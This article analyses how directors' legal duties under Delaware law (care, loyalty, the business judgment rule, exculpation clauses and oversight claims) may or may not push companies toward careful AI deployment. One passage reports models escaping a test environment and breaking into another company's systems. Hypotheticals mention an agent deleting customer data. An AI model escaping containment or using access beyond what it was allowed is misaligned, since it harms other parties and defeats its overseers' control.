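# Directors' legal duties as an incentive for safe AI deployment

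## What duties do directors owe, and how could they make a company careful with AI?

A company's directors sit on its board, which oversees the managers and answers to the shareholders who elect it. The law requires directors to take care over the company's decisions and to put its interests ahead of their own. A director who breaches either duty can be taken to court and, in principle, have to pay for the company's loss with their own money.

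Patrick Meson, corporate counsel at a New York investment bank, argues that a decision to build or deploy an AI system exposes directors to personal legal risk before anyone switches the system on. If he is right, laws written without AI in mind give directors a personal reason to check what their company releases. The strength of that reason depends on what directors' duties require and whether anyone can enforce them.

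Delaware law sets directors' duties at most large US companies. A US company chooses which state's corporate law governs it and need not do business in that state. According to Meson, roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, are incorporated in Delaware.

### Where AI decisions get made

The basic rule, in the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, is that the board manages the company's business or directs others who manage it. In a large company, executives nearly always manage the business under the board's direction, while the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives. The board can delegate powers to committees of its members. Directors can also rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts, as long as the company chose those experts with reasonable care.

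Most decisions about AI never reach a board. Meson writes that a request for a new tool comes from human resources or finance, with paperwork that looks like any other software subscription. He thinks companies are wrong to treat it like one, because the company that deploys a tool generally stays answerable for what the tool does. He cites a market analysis in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability at the monthly subscription fee.

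Some 17% of S&P 500 boards now have a technology committee, up from 10% in 2018, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Most companies have instead added AI to the work of an existing committee, usually the audit committee. In *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, Wenger (2026) found that 54% of S&P 100 companies described some board-level oversight of AI in the documents they sent shareholders before their 2025 annual votes. Of those, 63% gave the job to a committee and 37% to the whole board. The other 46% may discuss AI in the boardroom without disclosing it. At Meta, a privacy and product compliance committee oversees AI, along with content and the well-being of young users.

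OpenAI has gone further by giving its Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release it finds unsafe. Fortune (2025) gave the examples of a system that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction and a chatbot so badly designed that it damages people's mental health. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI.

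Even there, employees below the board make many of the decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain points out that employees had decided how to test the models, whether to supervise them and how soon to resume after a partial fix. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

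### Care, loyalty and the benefit of the doubt

The **duty of care** requires directors to inform themselves and to decide with reasonable attention. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, judges look at how much time the directors had, what information they reviewed and how critically, and whether they took expert advice. For an AI release, that would mean reviewing the relevant test results and asking about gaps in them, though directors would not have to understand how a language model works. The standard is also low, since a breach takes gross negligence, which the guide explains as a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful person in that position.

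The **duty of loyalty** requires directors to act in good faith for the company and not for private ends. The classic breach is self-dealing, as when a director votes for a contract that enriches a firm she owns. Directors also may not have the company break the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that it has ways of complying with the law. That last requirement is the basis for oversight claims, which are suits alleging that directors in bad faith failed to set up or heed a system for spotting problems. For AI, these compliance duties probably matter more than the rule against self-dealing. A board that ships a product it knows breaks privacy law breaches the duty of loyalty, even if no director gains personally.

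The **business judgment rule** makes it harder to hold directors liable for breaching these duties. Judges presume that directors decided in good faith, on an informed basis and without a conflict of interest. Unless a plaintiff overturns that presumption, judges do not second-guess the decision, even if it turns out to have been unwise. The reasoning is that shareholders want directors to take risks, and directors who expect a judge to review their decisions in hindsight will take too few.

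The law examines how directors decided and hardly at all what they chose, which is a problem for AI safety. A board that studies a risky model, takes advice and releases it has probably breached no duty, even if its decision proves disastrously wrong. The exculpation clause, a charter term that frees directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, then removes most of the liability that remains.

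Directors also owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, not to a customer whom a chatbot misleads. The duties give directors a reason to consider the customer's injury when it costs the company money, through a fine, a lawsuit or lost business.

### Who can sue, and for whose money

When careless directors cost a company money, the legal claim against them belongs to the company. But the board controls the company's lawsuits, so it would have to sue its own members. A shareholder can instead bring a **derivative suit** on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

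Shareholders can sue for themselves only over a loss of their own. In *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin, & Jenrette, Inc* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court held that whether a suit is direct or derivative depends on who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. If a botched AI launch costs the company money and its shares fall as a result, the company suffered the harm and would receive the recovery, so the suit is derivative.

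Before bringing a derivative suit, a shareholder must ask the board to sue, unless the board could not judge the request impartially. Many cases fail at this step, known as the **demand requirement**. It applied in a dispute at Facebook, where the board approved a change to the company's shares in 2016 that would have let the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, sell most of his stock and keep voting control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. It had spent more than $20 million on its defence and then paid the plaintiffs' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund brought a derivative suit to recover that money without asking the board first.

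The fund lost. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the judges set three questions for a court to ask about each director on the board:

1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

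If the answer to any of them is yes for at least half the board, the shareholder can skip the request. Facebook had nine directors, so the fund needed five. Facebook did not defend the impartiality of three, including Zuckerberg, so the fund needed two of the four others it challenged. The court saw no adequate reason to doubt three of those four, leaving the fund short of five. One of the three was Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix. Netflix bought advertising from Facebook, and Hastings gave to causes similar to Zuckerberg's, but the court did not think either fact made him beholden.

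An ordinary AI release is even harder to fit into this test. Directors who approve a new product seldom gain anything from it that other shareholders do not, so the answer to the first question is usually no. The answer to the third can be yes only if the answer to one of the others is yes for somebody. That leaves the second, and the court held that claims covered by the exculpation clause do not count towards it. In practice, the shareholder needs specific facts that point to bad faith from the outset.

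The plaintiff in a derivative suit must also have owned shares at the time of the events, as Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation* explains, and the suit generally cannot settle without court approval and notice to the other shareholders. A special committee of the company's directors may take the case over, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Distinction Between Direct and Derivative Shareholder Claims*. An impartial board can also decline to pursue a claim it would probably win if it thinks the time and money are better spent elsewhere.

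A **securities class action** avoids all this because the loss is the investors' own. People who bought the company's shares during a given period claim that false or misleading statements distorted the price. They sue together for what they lost when the truth came out, and any money recovered goes to them. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) counted 121 such suits in those six months. Fifteen were related to AI, and these accounted for 73% of the fall in market value that the firm calculated across all the filings.

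Securities class actions are brought over misleading statements, so those figures don't directly measure pressure for safer AI. If a company releases a shoddy system but describes it accurately, investors have little to sue over. The suits encourage safety indirectly, by giving companies that boast about their safeguards a reason to have them.

Securities class actions are often accompanied by derivative suits over the same or similar allegations. *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (Bulan, Davis and Hingorani, 2026) examined 624 securities class actions that settled between 2019 and mid-2026 and found a parallel derivative suit in 301 of them. It traced settlements in 164 of those derivative suits. Only 24% of these settlements brought money beyond the lawyers' fees, with a median of $9.2 million, while 93% included changes to how the company governs itself. The other 137 derivative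 suits had been dismissed, were still pending or had outcomes that could not be determined.

### The incentive as a chain

A director who wonders how much to worry is, in effect, estimating a product of five terms:

expected personal cost = p1 × p2 × p3 × S × f

- p1 is the chance that careless deployment causes the company a loss traceable to the board.
- p2 is the chance that, given such a loss, someone able to sue does so.
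- p3 is the chance that the suit survives dismissal.
- S is the sum paid, on average, in suits that survive.
- f is the share of that sum the director bears personally.

Because the terms multiply, strengthening one achieves little while another is near zero. A director is not deterred by a billion-dollar settlement if an insurer pays all of it, or by full personal liability if nobody can sue.

The terms tend to rise together, though. In the settlements that Bulan and colleagues studied, derivative suits that brought in money accompanied much larger class actions (a median of $38.2 million, against $12.2 million for the rest). The US securities regulator also acted more often in those cases (25.6%, against 13.6%). So the threat is probably concentrated in a few large scandals, and a director might reasonably ignore it for minor failures and take it seriously for catastrophic ones.

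A director's incentive to be careful is the difference between the expected cost of being careless and the expected cost of being careful. If shareholders sue after every sharp fall in the share price, whatever the board did, the threat of a suit is expensive but gives directors no reason to take more care. A board can also make a suit easier to dismiss without making the product safer, for example by keeping thorough minutes and commissioning a consultant's report.

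The formula also leaves out consequences other than damages. Directors may have to testify, and their papers may become public. Kolter's account of the two delays came out that way, in the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Directors' reputations also suffer. Shareholders can usually vote a director out, with or without cause, but not against the wishes of a founder who holds most of the votes. Other companies may stop offering board seats, and some of the settlements that Bulan and colleagues describe limit how many other boards a director may join. Settlements can also bring new independent directors or formal reports to a board committee, which take up directors' time and some of their freedom.

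Insurance does not restore a reputation or a lost board seat, so such losses may matter more to a wealthy director than money does. But many of them also depend on a lawsuit lasting, because one that is dismissed early produces little testimony. In the Facebook case, the Delaware judges said that protracted litigation, public scrutiny and reputational harm might once have swayed a director, but reasoned that the exculpation clause now removes the threat of a long fight over carelessness alone.

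### A chatbot, link by link

Suppose a furniture retailer puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. The customer service team buys it from a vendor, and the board sees a line about it in a quarterly report. The chatbot invents refund terms and tells some parents that a recalled cot is safe.

The retailer now faces refunds, legal claims and perhaps a fine, and its contract with the vendor probably leaves it with most of the loss. Holding the directors responsible is harder, because they never made a decision about the assistant and had no obvious reason to ask about it. If the loss is small relative to the retailer's sales, the share price does not move and no lawyer takes an interest. But if a child is hurt, the newspapers report it and the shares drop, investors who bought because the retailer called its assistant "reliable" may bring a class action over that claim. A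 shareholder who has held stock since before the launch may also file a derivative suit alleging that the board failed in its oversight.

The case most likely stops here. Being asleep is carelessness, which the exculpation clause covers, and most of the directors can judge a request to sue impartially. The suit gets further only if the shareholder can show something worse, such as a memo telling the directors about the cot and a meeting at which they moved on to the next item. Even then it would probably settle, quite possibly for a new reporting line to the audit committee and the lawyers' fees. Any money paid would go to the retailer, and the directors would turn to their insurer before using their own savings.

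## When would a careless decision to release an AI system make directors liable?

Directors who carelessly approve an AI release are very unlikely to pay damages for it under Delaware law. A shareholder first has to overcome the business judgment rule, which requires proof of gross negligence. Even then the suit normally fails, because most companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for gross negligence.

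### What counts as gross negligence

To rebut the business judgment rule in a suit over a careless product launch, a plaintiff will mainly argue that the directors did not inform themselves. Delaware courts ask whether the directors considered all material information reasonably available to them before deciding.

Directors can fall some way short of their duty of care without being liable. A driver who glances at a phone and hits a cyclist is liable for ordinary negligence, but directors are liable for careless decisions only if they were grossly negligent. Delaware judges have described gross negligence as reckless indifference or conduct beyond the bounds of reason. This is close to recklessness. The main difference is that a reckless person usually sees the danger and goes ahead anyway, whereas a director can be grossly negligent by never asking the question that would have revealed it.

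The best-known example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, proposed selling it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share. He based the price on how much debt a buyer could repay from the company's cash flow, and nobody had worked out what the company was worth. Pritzker wanted an answer within three days, so Van Gorkom called a Saturday board meeting without telling most of the directors why. He described the deal for 20 minutes and gave them no documents. They approved it after about two hours, and he signed the agreement at a party that evening before any director had read it.

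The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent, without deciding whether $55 was too low. The directors pointed out that the price was 45% above the market price of $38, and that the five outsiders on the board were four chief executives and a former business school dean. The court replied that neither fact showed what the company was worth. The directors could easily have found out more. The finance chief, who was in the room, had told them that $55 was at the bottom of the fair range, but no director asked him why, or whether his department could value the company in the 36 hours before Pritzker's deadline.

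The equivalent for AI would be a board that approves a launch without asking the head of testing, who is in the room, what the tests found. But a court would probably expect less of that board than of Trans Union's, because Delaware law requires directors to approve a merger but not a product launch. Open Casebook describes *Van Gorkom* as the only case in which Delaware courts made directors without a conflict of interest pay for a lack of care, and doubts that a court would do the same on those facts today.

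### Relying on other people's reports

Few directors can test an AI model themselves, so they depend mostly on what others tell them. They may rely on others in good faith, but only within limits. In *Van Gorkom* the court said that a report must bear on the decision, and that directors are entitled to "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's talk did not qualify because he had not read the agreement he was describing, and the finance chief's remarks did not qualify because he had never tried to value the company. But the court did not require an outside valuation, and it observed that insiders often know a business better than outsiders do.

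A board could therefore rely on its own safety team's evaluation of a model without hiring an auditor. Its reliance would be harder to defend if the evaluation covered an earlier version, or if the board used a vendor's brochure, since the vendor's sales staff were not chosen to give impartial advice.

Some directors also use AI tools to analyse board papers. The law covers statements by officers, employees, committees and "any other person" with the right expertise, which may not include a chatbot. In a note on Mondaq, a law firm advises directors to rely on the people who check an AI tool's output, not on the output itself. Montagnani and Passador (2026) think courts should defer to directors only if such tools support human judgment. They warn that if the tools replace it, the business judgment rule may protect "abdication".

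### The clause that ends most care claims

*Van Gorkom* alarmed directors, and the price of their liability insurance soared. In 1986 Delaware's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of its corporation law, which lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for breach of duty. The Delaware Code lists what the charter cannot excuse:

- a breach of the duty of loyalty
- acts that are not in good faith, or that involve intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law
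- unlawful dividends and share buybacks
- any transaction that gave the director an improper personal benefit.

That leaves carelessness, including gross negligence. Such clauses are now "ubiquitous", according to Vick, in *Cooking Caremark?*.

An exculpation clause covers only damages owed to the company or its shareholders. A regulator or an injured customer can still sue a director if some other law allows it, and a judge can still order a board to stop doing something. But shareholders who sue over a bad AI launch usually do so after the harm and seek damages, which the clause blocks.

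The clause can also end a suit before a judge decides whether the directors were careless. As the Facebook case showed, a claim that the clause covers does not help a shareholder get around the demand requirement. Delaware courts have therefore had few chances to say what a careful board would do before releasing an AI system.

### Executives have less protection

Executives make many more decisions about AI than directors do, but Delaware did not let company charters exculpate them until August 2022. *Delaware Authorizes 102(b)(7) Exculpation of Senior Officers* (Jones Day, 2022) explains that senior officers get more limited protection than directors, and only if the charter provides for it. The protection covers top posts, such as chief executive and chief financial officer, and a company's highest-paid executives, so a head of AI safety might not qualify.

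The extension also does not let a charter excuse an officer in a suit brought by the company, or by shareholders on its behalf (a derivative suit). Since a failed AI launch mainly harms the company, the clause does little to protect the executive responsible for the launch. It helps more in class actions over shareholders' own losses, such as a suit claiming that officers misled them before a merger vote.

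In principle, then, a chief executive who rushes out an AI system is more exposed than the directors who approved it. But a shareholder would normally have to ask the board to sue, and directors may not want to sue over a launch they supported. The executive faces more risk if someone else, such as a new owner or a bankruptcy trustee, takes control of the company. The law firm Mintz (2022) points out that outside advisers can also be liable for helping an officer breach the duty of care, even if the charter excuses the officer.

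### Why judges do not second-guess risk

Shareholders of the bank Citigroup sued its directors for missing what they said was an obvious danger. The bank had about $55 billion tied up in subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit), and it lost billions when the housing market fell. The shareholders said the directors should have heeded warnings that included a newspaper column by the economist Paul Krugman, bankruptcies among mortgage lenders and downgrades of mortgage bonds.

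Delaware's Court of Chancery, where most of the state's corporate cases begin, dismissed these claims in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). William Chandler, then its chief judge, reasoned that a loss does not show that the decision behind it was bad, because the directors may have misjudged the risk or may have judged it correctly and been unlucky. A judge who already knows the outcome will tend to think it was foreseeable.

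The warnings concerned the market in general, and Chandler saw no sign in them of wrongdoing inside the bank. He left open the possibility that directors could be liable for failing to monitor a business risk. The lawyers Gentile and Christensen (2009) concluded in *In re Citigroup* that such a duty might still exist in theory but would be extraordinarily hard to enforce.

The same reasoning would protect a board that released a model after its experts put the chance of a serious failure at 1%, even if the failure then happened. It would probably also protect a board whose experts had got the number badly wrong. Hindsight may be less of a problem with AI than with mortgages, because developers often test a model before release and write down the results, so a judge can see what the board knew. Those records may show that the board knew of a risk, but a board is allowed to accept a risk it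 understands.

Chandler also held that directors with special expertise do not face a higher standard of oversight. A machine-learning researcher can therefore join a board without taking on a stricter duty, although what a director understood can still be evidence of bad faith.

### One launch, two boards

Suppose a software company sells hospitals an AI assistant that suggests drug doses to nurses. The assistant recommends dangerous doses for some children, and the company loses $200 million in settlements and cancelled contracts. A shareholder brings a derivative suit against the directors. The company's charter has the usual exculpation clause.

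Suppose a board spends ten minutes approving an AI assistant, based on a two-page briefing that calls it accurate and warns that a competitor is about to launch. A court would ask who wrote the briefing, whether the directors had good reason to trust it, what else they could easily have seen, and whether the decision was really urgent. If the company had test results and nobody asked for them, the comparison with *Van Gorkom* is fair. But a modern court might still find that accepting a manager's written assurance was not gross negligence.

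A court would probably never have to decide whether the directors were careless, because the charter's exculpation clause covers carelessness and the suit therefore fails at the demand requirement. The case would be different if the directors had told the staff not to show them the results. Chandler wrote that a director who consciously disregards an obligation to be reasonably informed acts in bad faith, and no charter can excuse bad faith.

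In another case, the directors read test results showing that, in 3% of simulated cases involving children, the assistant suggested more than twice the safe dose. The head of testing recommended a three-month delay. The directors discussed it for two hours, added a warning to the product and approved the launch. A claim that they breached their duty of care is weaker than one against a board that hurried its decision, because they were well informed, even though many people would think worse of what they did.

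The shareholder would have to show bad faith. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's definition, which Chandler quoted, that includes acting for a purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law or deliberately ignoring a known duty. Selling a flawed product in the hope of profit is not automatically any of these, so the business judgment rule would probably defeat the claim. But neither the rule nor the clause would protect directors who released the assistant knowing it lacked a required licence, or who agreed to hide the results from a regulator, because they would have knowingly broken the law.

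Some lawyers might think an informed board is at greater risk of liability. Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026) write in *AI in the Boardroom* that consciously disregarding known AI risks could count as a lack of good faith, particularly if AI is critical to the business. That argument is most plausible against a board that received the 3% figure and never discussed it. It is harder to accuse directors of disregarding a risk they weighed and accepted. A suit over failure to monitor a product after launch, like the one over Boeing's aircraft, would raise different questions.

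Neither board is likely to pay anything. Reading the results also left a record of what the directors knew, which injured patients' lawyers could use against the company. A director who cared only about personal liability would have little reason to ask for the longer report. These predictions are based on older cases, though. According to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, Delaware courts had made no final decision on an oversight claim about AI as of June 2026.

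### Could a board be liable for moving too slowly?

Some lawyers warn that directors could also be liable for failing to use AI. *The Duty of Supervision in the Age of Generative AI*, by Tiano, Rapoport and colleagues, says that directors who ignore the risks of generative AI and fail "to capitalize on the benefits" risk personal liability. Nithya Das, chief legal officer of Diligent, which sells software to boards, answered "Absolutely" when Governance Intelligence asked her whether failing to use AI could breach directors' duties.

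The part of Tiano and colleagues' warning about missing AI's benefits has little support in Delaware law. The oversight cases they cite concern boards and executives accused of missing misconduct or safety problems, and in none of them did a court punish a company for missing an opportunity. Courts have been very forgiving about missed opportunities. In an example from Open Casebook, a New York court cleared American Express's directors even though they had passed up a tax benefit worth about $80 million in today's money for no convincing reason. The gains from adopting AI quickly are much less certain than a tax benefit.

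Das mainly discussed directors' own use of AI, such as to compare their company's cybersecurity with that of its peers. Her argument has some merit, because the duty of care covers information that is reasonably available, and AI tools make more information easier to get. But a director who gets the same information from a consultant meets the duty just as well.

Never considering AI is riskier for directors than deciding to wait, because the business judgment rule protects decisions, and a board that has not thought about AI has not made one. *Can a Board of Directors Breach their Duties by Ignoring AI?*, by the Canadian law firm Lawson Lundell, says that ignoring AI could be a breach and warns directors against answering "we never discussed that". A board that studied AI and chose to wait has a much better answer. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026),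 which compares Australia and Ireland, similarly finds that shareholders would struggle to challenge a board for adopting AI or for declining to.

The business judgment rule therefore permits careful deployment without requiring it. A board that holds a model back for three months to fix a fault, and loses customers to a rival, gets the same deference as a board that launches on time. Fear of a lawsuit is not a good excuse for rushing. Trans Union's directors said their lawyer had warned them that they might be sued if they rejected Pritzker's offer. The court answered that directors often face suits whatever they decide, and that directors protected by the business judgment rule are not ultimately liable for refusing an offer.

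## When is failing to watch over AI a breach of duty?

Because the exculpation clause does not cover bad faith, shareholders who want a board to pay for an AI failure usually have to bring an oversight claim. Most of these claims fail early, and those that survive generally concern companies that broke the law. Many AI failures don't fit that pattern, because a system can do great damage without anyone breaking a law.

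### What counts as bad faith

Oversight claims are also called Caremark claims, named for a health-care company that paid about $250 million after its employees made illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop the payments. When the suit settled in 1996, William Allen, the Delaware judge reviewing the settlement, explained when directors are liable for lawbreaking they did not know about.

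He held that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt at all to set up a reasonable reporting system, would show bad faith. Berchem and Lian reproduce his reasons in *Oversight Failures on Workplace Misconduct Can Support Fiduciary Duty Claims*. He thought a demanding test would make qualified people more willing to join boards while still pushing them to do the job in good faith. He also called failure of oversight possibly the hardest theory in corporate law on which to win a judgment.

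The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways for directors to fail it. The judge Morgan Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, quotes the wording:

- In a no-system claim, the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- In a red-flag claim, they had a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", which left them unaware of problems that needed their attention.

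In most red-flag claims, plaintiffs allege that the board received a clear warning and did nothing. Either claim requires that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

*Stone* also placed this kind of neglect under the duty of loyalty. A director who knowingly abandons the company's interests is disloyal to it, even if she gains nothing. The exculpation clause therefore cannot defeat an oversight claim, and a shareholder can get past the demand requirement if the complaint alleges specific enough facts.

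Directors seldom write down that they are ignoring their duty, so judges infer it from how little the board did or how clear the warning was. Shareholders can inspect some of a company's internal records before they sue, so the evidence often comes from board minutes and presentations.

Evidence of a poor effort is not enough to show a breach. Zurn repeats an earlier court's remark that there is "a vast difference between an inadequate or flawed effort" and a conscious disregard of duty. A board that hears about AI once a year, from an executive who barely understands it, has probably been careless but not disloyal.

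### The risks a board cannot leave to managers

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made no-system claims more plausible against companies with one obvious danger. Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest US ice-cream makers, had an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2015. To avoid bankruptcy, it took money from a private equity investor on terms that greatly diluted existing shareholders, one of whom sued the directors.

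The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because managers and outsiders had reported to the board on the company's operations, according to Jackson Walker's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Directors' Fiduciary Duties Require Monitoring Mission-Critical Risks*. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Food safety was the "most central consumer safety and legal compliance issue" facing the company, as Spivey, Phillips and Pryor (2019) recount in *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*. Despite the general reports on operations, the judges found it reasonable to infer from the complaint that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

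*Marchand* requires directors to make an effort to monitor the central risk but leaves the method to them. For a company that sells hospitals an AI assistant that suggests drug doses, a dangerous dose is the equivalent of listeria. Regular reports on sales, reliability and customer satisfaction would probably not protect its directors if nobody had arranged for them to hear about harmed patients. A furniture retailer's directors face less legal risk over its chatbot, since few would call it central to the business.

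AI can also become central to a company because the company uses it to obey the law. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), law professor Pierluigi Matera gives the examples of banks that use machine learning to detect money laundering and technology companies that use automated systems to meet content-moderation duties. If such a system fails, the company may break the law thousands of times before anyone notices.

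The court in *Marchand* decided only that the case could go ahead, and the trial did not end until March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called it the first oversight trial to finish, since an earlier one, over privacy at Meta, had settled. Bloomberg Law thought Blue Bell's directors would very probably win, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court. So for thirty years Delaware judges have mostly decided which complaints can go to trial, and have said much less about what a shareholder must prove to win there.

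### When the company has broken no law

Delaware judges distinguish legal risk, the risk that the company breaks the law, from business risk, the risk that a lawful plan turns out badly. Nearly all successful oversight claims involve legal risk. The closest precedent for an AI failure that breaks no law is *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), which concerned the software company SolarWinds. According to the law firm Proskauer, hackers inserted malicious code into the company's Orion software in 2020 and used it to infect customers who ran the software.

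Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity, which is about as central to a software company as clean factories are to an ice-cream maker. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. In passages that Zurn quotes, the judge reasoned that unless a law requires more, a board deciding how much effort to spend on stopping criminals is weighing a business risk, "the quintessential board function". He allowed that in "an extreme hypothetical" directors might handle a business risk in such bad faith that they would be liable, but no Delaware court had imposed liability on that basis alone. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023. According to the law firm Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim*, the claims that survive have generally involved breaches of a statute or regulation.

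The reasoning in *Bingle* would cover much of what can go wrong with AI. A coding agent might delete customers' data, a trading model might lose large sums, or criminals might steal a model or use it to commit fraud. Each could ruin a company that had complied with every law. The ruling fits misuse by criminals especially well, because SolarWinds was a victim of crime. If a developer's directors never discussed misuse, most people would think they had done their job badly, but they would still have a good chance of getting a suit dismissed. Their position would be weaker if a statute required the company to guard against misuse, since the risk would then be a legal one.

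Directors of companies that buy AI have a further defence. In *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial* (2026), the Court of Chancery held that directors must oversee their own company's compliance but do not have to detect wrongdoing at other companies, even ones to which their company has a large financial exposure. The law firm Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026) describes the ruling. A retailer's board therefore probably does not have to find out whether its chatbot vendor collected training data illegally. It would still have to oversee the retailer's own compliance, for example with privacy law when customers type their details into the chatbot.

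The usual justification for the distinction is that judges can apply it without second-guessing directors. In the words of a 2023 Delaware decision, "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Directors may take risks with the company's money but may not choose to break the law, so a judge who punishes deliberate lawbreaking doesn't override any choice they were entitled to make.

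That is persuasive for a rule such as a ban on selling contaminated food. It is less persuasive for legal standards such as "reasonable" security, which leave nearly as much to judgment as a business decision does. The distinction also has little to do with how much shareholders lose. *Splitting Caremark's Atom* attributes the problem to Delaware using a single duty both to protect investors from bad managers and to help enforce public law. Because courts generally require a violation of law, directors escape liability for even catastrophic failures to monitor ordinary business risks. The article proposes splitting the duty in two.

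In *What Should Caremark Encompass?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law professor Claire Hill argues for a broader duty of oversight. She notes that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defines compliance risk to include a company's breach of its own code of ethics or of a binding industry code. Under that kind of definition, an AI developer that ignored its own published safety policy might face an oversight claim even if the policy had no legal force. Hill thinks a broader duty could work largely through judges' comments on how directors ought to behave, without many more directors having to pay.

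It is not entirely clear whether directors can breach their duty by ignoring a risk that involves no violation of law. Zurn quotes one decision under which the ignored risk must be an obvious violation of law, and another under which a red flag can show that the company was breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". She did not have to choose between them in the case before her. Shareholders suing over an AI disaster that broke no law would rely on the second wording, and would need to point to a warning far more specific than a general concern about the technology.

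### Boeing, before and after

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the board, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed most of the case to proceed. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the complaint adequately alleged both forms of oversight failure, namely that the board had set up no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored red flags between the two crashes. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021) notes that those red flags included press reports about the crashes.

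The parties settled two months later. Boeing was to receive $237.5 million and change how its board worked. It created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors and a safety organisation that reported to the committee. It also committed to having at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety, and it separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

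In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. To repair faulty rivets nearby, Boeing workers had removed four bolts from the plug and never put them back. Nobody on the job that day had experience of opening and closing door plugs. Nobody inspected the work or recorded that the bolts had come out. The US aviation regulator then audited the company and alleged 97 instances of noncompliance. Accident investigators found "systemic nonconformance issues".

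Shareholders sued again, and the case went to the same judge. On August 13, 2026 Zurn dismissed all of it.

The factory may have had serious problems, but the directors now discussed safety at every meeting. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It and the audit committee regularly received reports of defective parts from suppliers, inexperienced workers, debris left inside aircraft and poor record-keeping. The shareholders obtained these reports and devoted 95 pages of their complaint to them, arguing that nearly every one was a red flag.

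Zurn rejected the argument. Many of the reports described business risks, such as recruiting after the pandemic. Some were too vague to warn anyone. For example, the directors knew that the regulator had sent letters of investigation, but the complaint did not show that they knew what the letters were about. Others, such as the reports on debris and unapproved parts, had no connection to the missing bolts, and a red flag has to concern misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. She concluded that the shareholders had found, at most, "yellow flags".

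Workers at Boeing stamp a record to certify that they have completed a required step, and some had been stamping incorrectly. A 2023 report to the audit committee stated that the rate of noncompliance had stayed steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had not yet produced a meaningful improvement. Although the directors knew this, Zurn saw no red flag, because managers had investigated the causes, retrained staff and improved their tracking, and the report did not disclose a need for the board to act. On this reasoning, directors can know for two years that a required procedure is going wrong and remain safe from suit, as long as managers are visibly working on it.

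The shareholders also argued that the board had approved production schedules that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Their claim resembled one in a suit over Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive allegedly flouted mine-safety laws to cut costs. But Boeing's targets did not themselves break any law, and Boeing had delayed them several times when problems arose. An AI developer's aggressive release dates would probably get the same protection, unless the directors knew that the company could meet them only by breaking the law.

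A federal court in Virginia had already allowed separate claims over the same events, alleging that Boeing misled investors about safety. Zurn did not think that decision helped the Delaware shareholders, because the federal claims were about what Boeing said about its oversight, while the Delaware claims were about the oversight itself. Directors can therefore defeat an oversight claim and still face a suit over the company's statements about safety.

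### The claims that survived

In January 2026 the Court of Chancery let an oversight claim proceed in *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford*. Shareholders of eXp World Holdings, which owns a real-estate brokerage, said its leaders had ignored credible reports that agents had sexually assaulted and harassed people. They alleged that the chief executive hid reports from the board and kept agents accused of misconduct because those agents brought in a lot of money. As Berchem and Lian explain, the court thought these allegations could support an inference that he had put his own finances ahead of the company's legal obligations. It also refused to dismiss claims against some other directors and officers.

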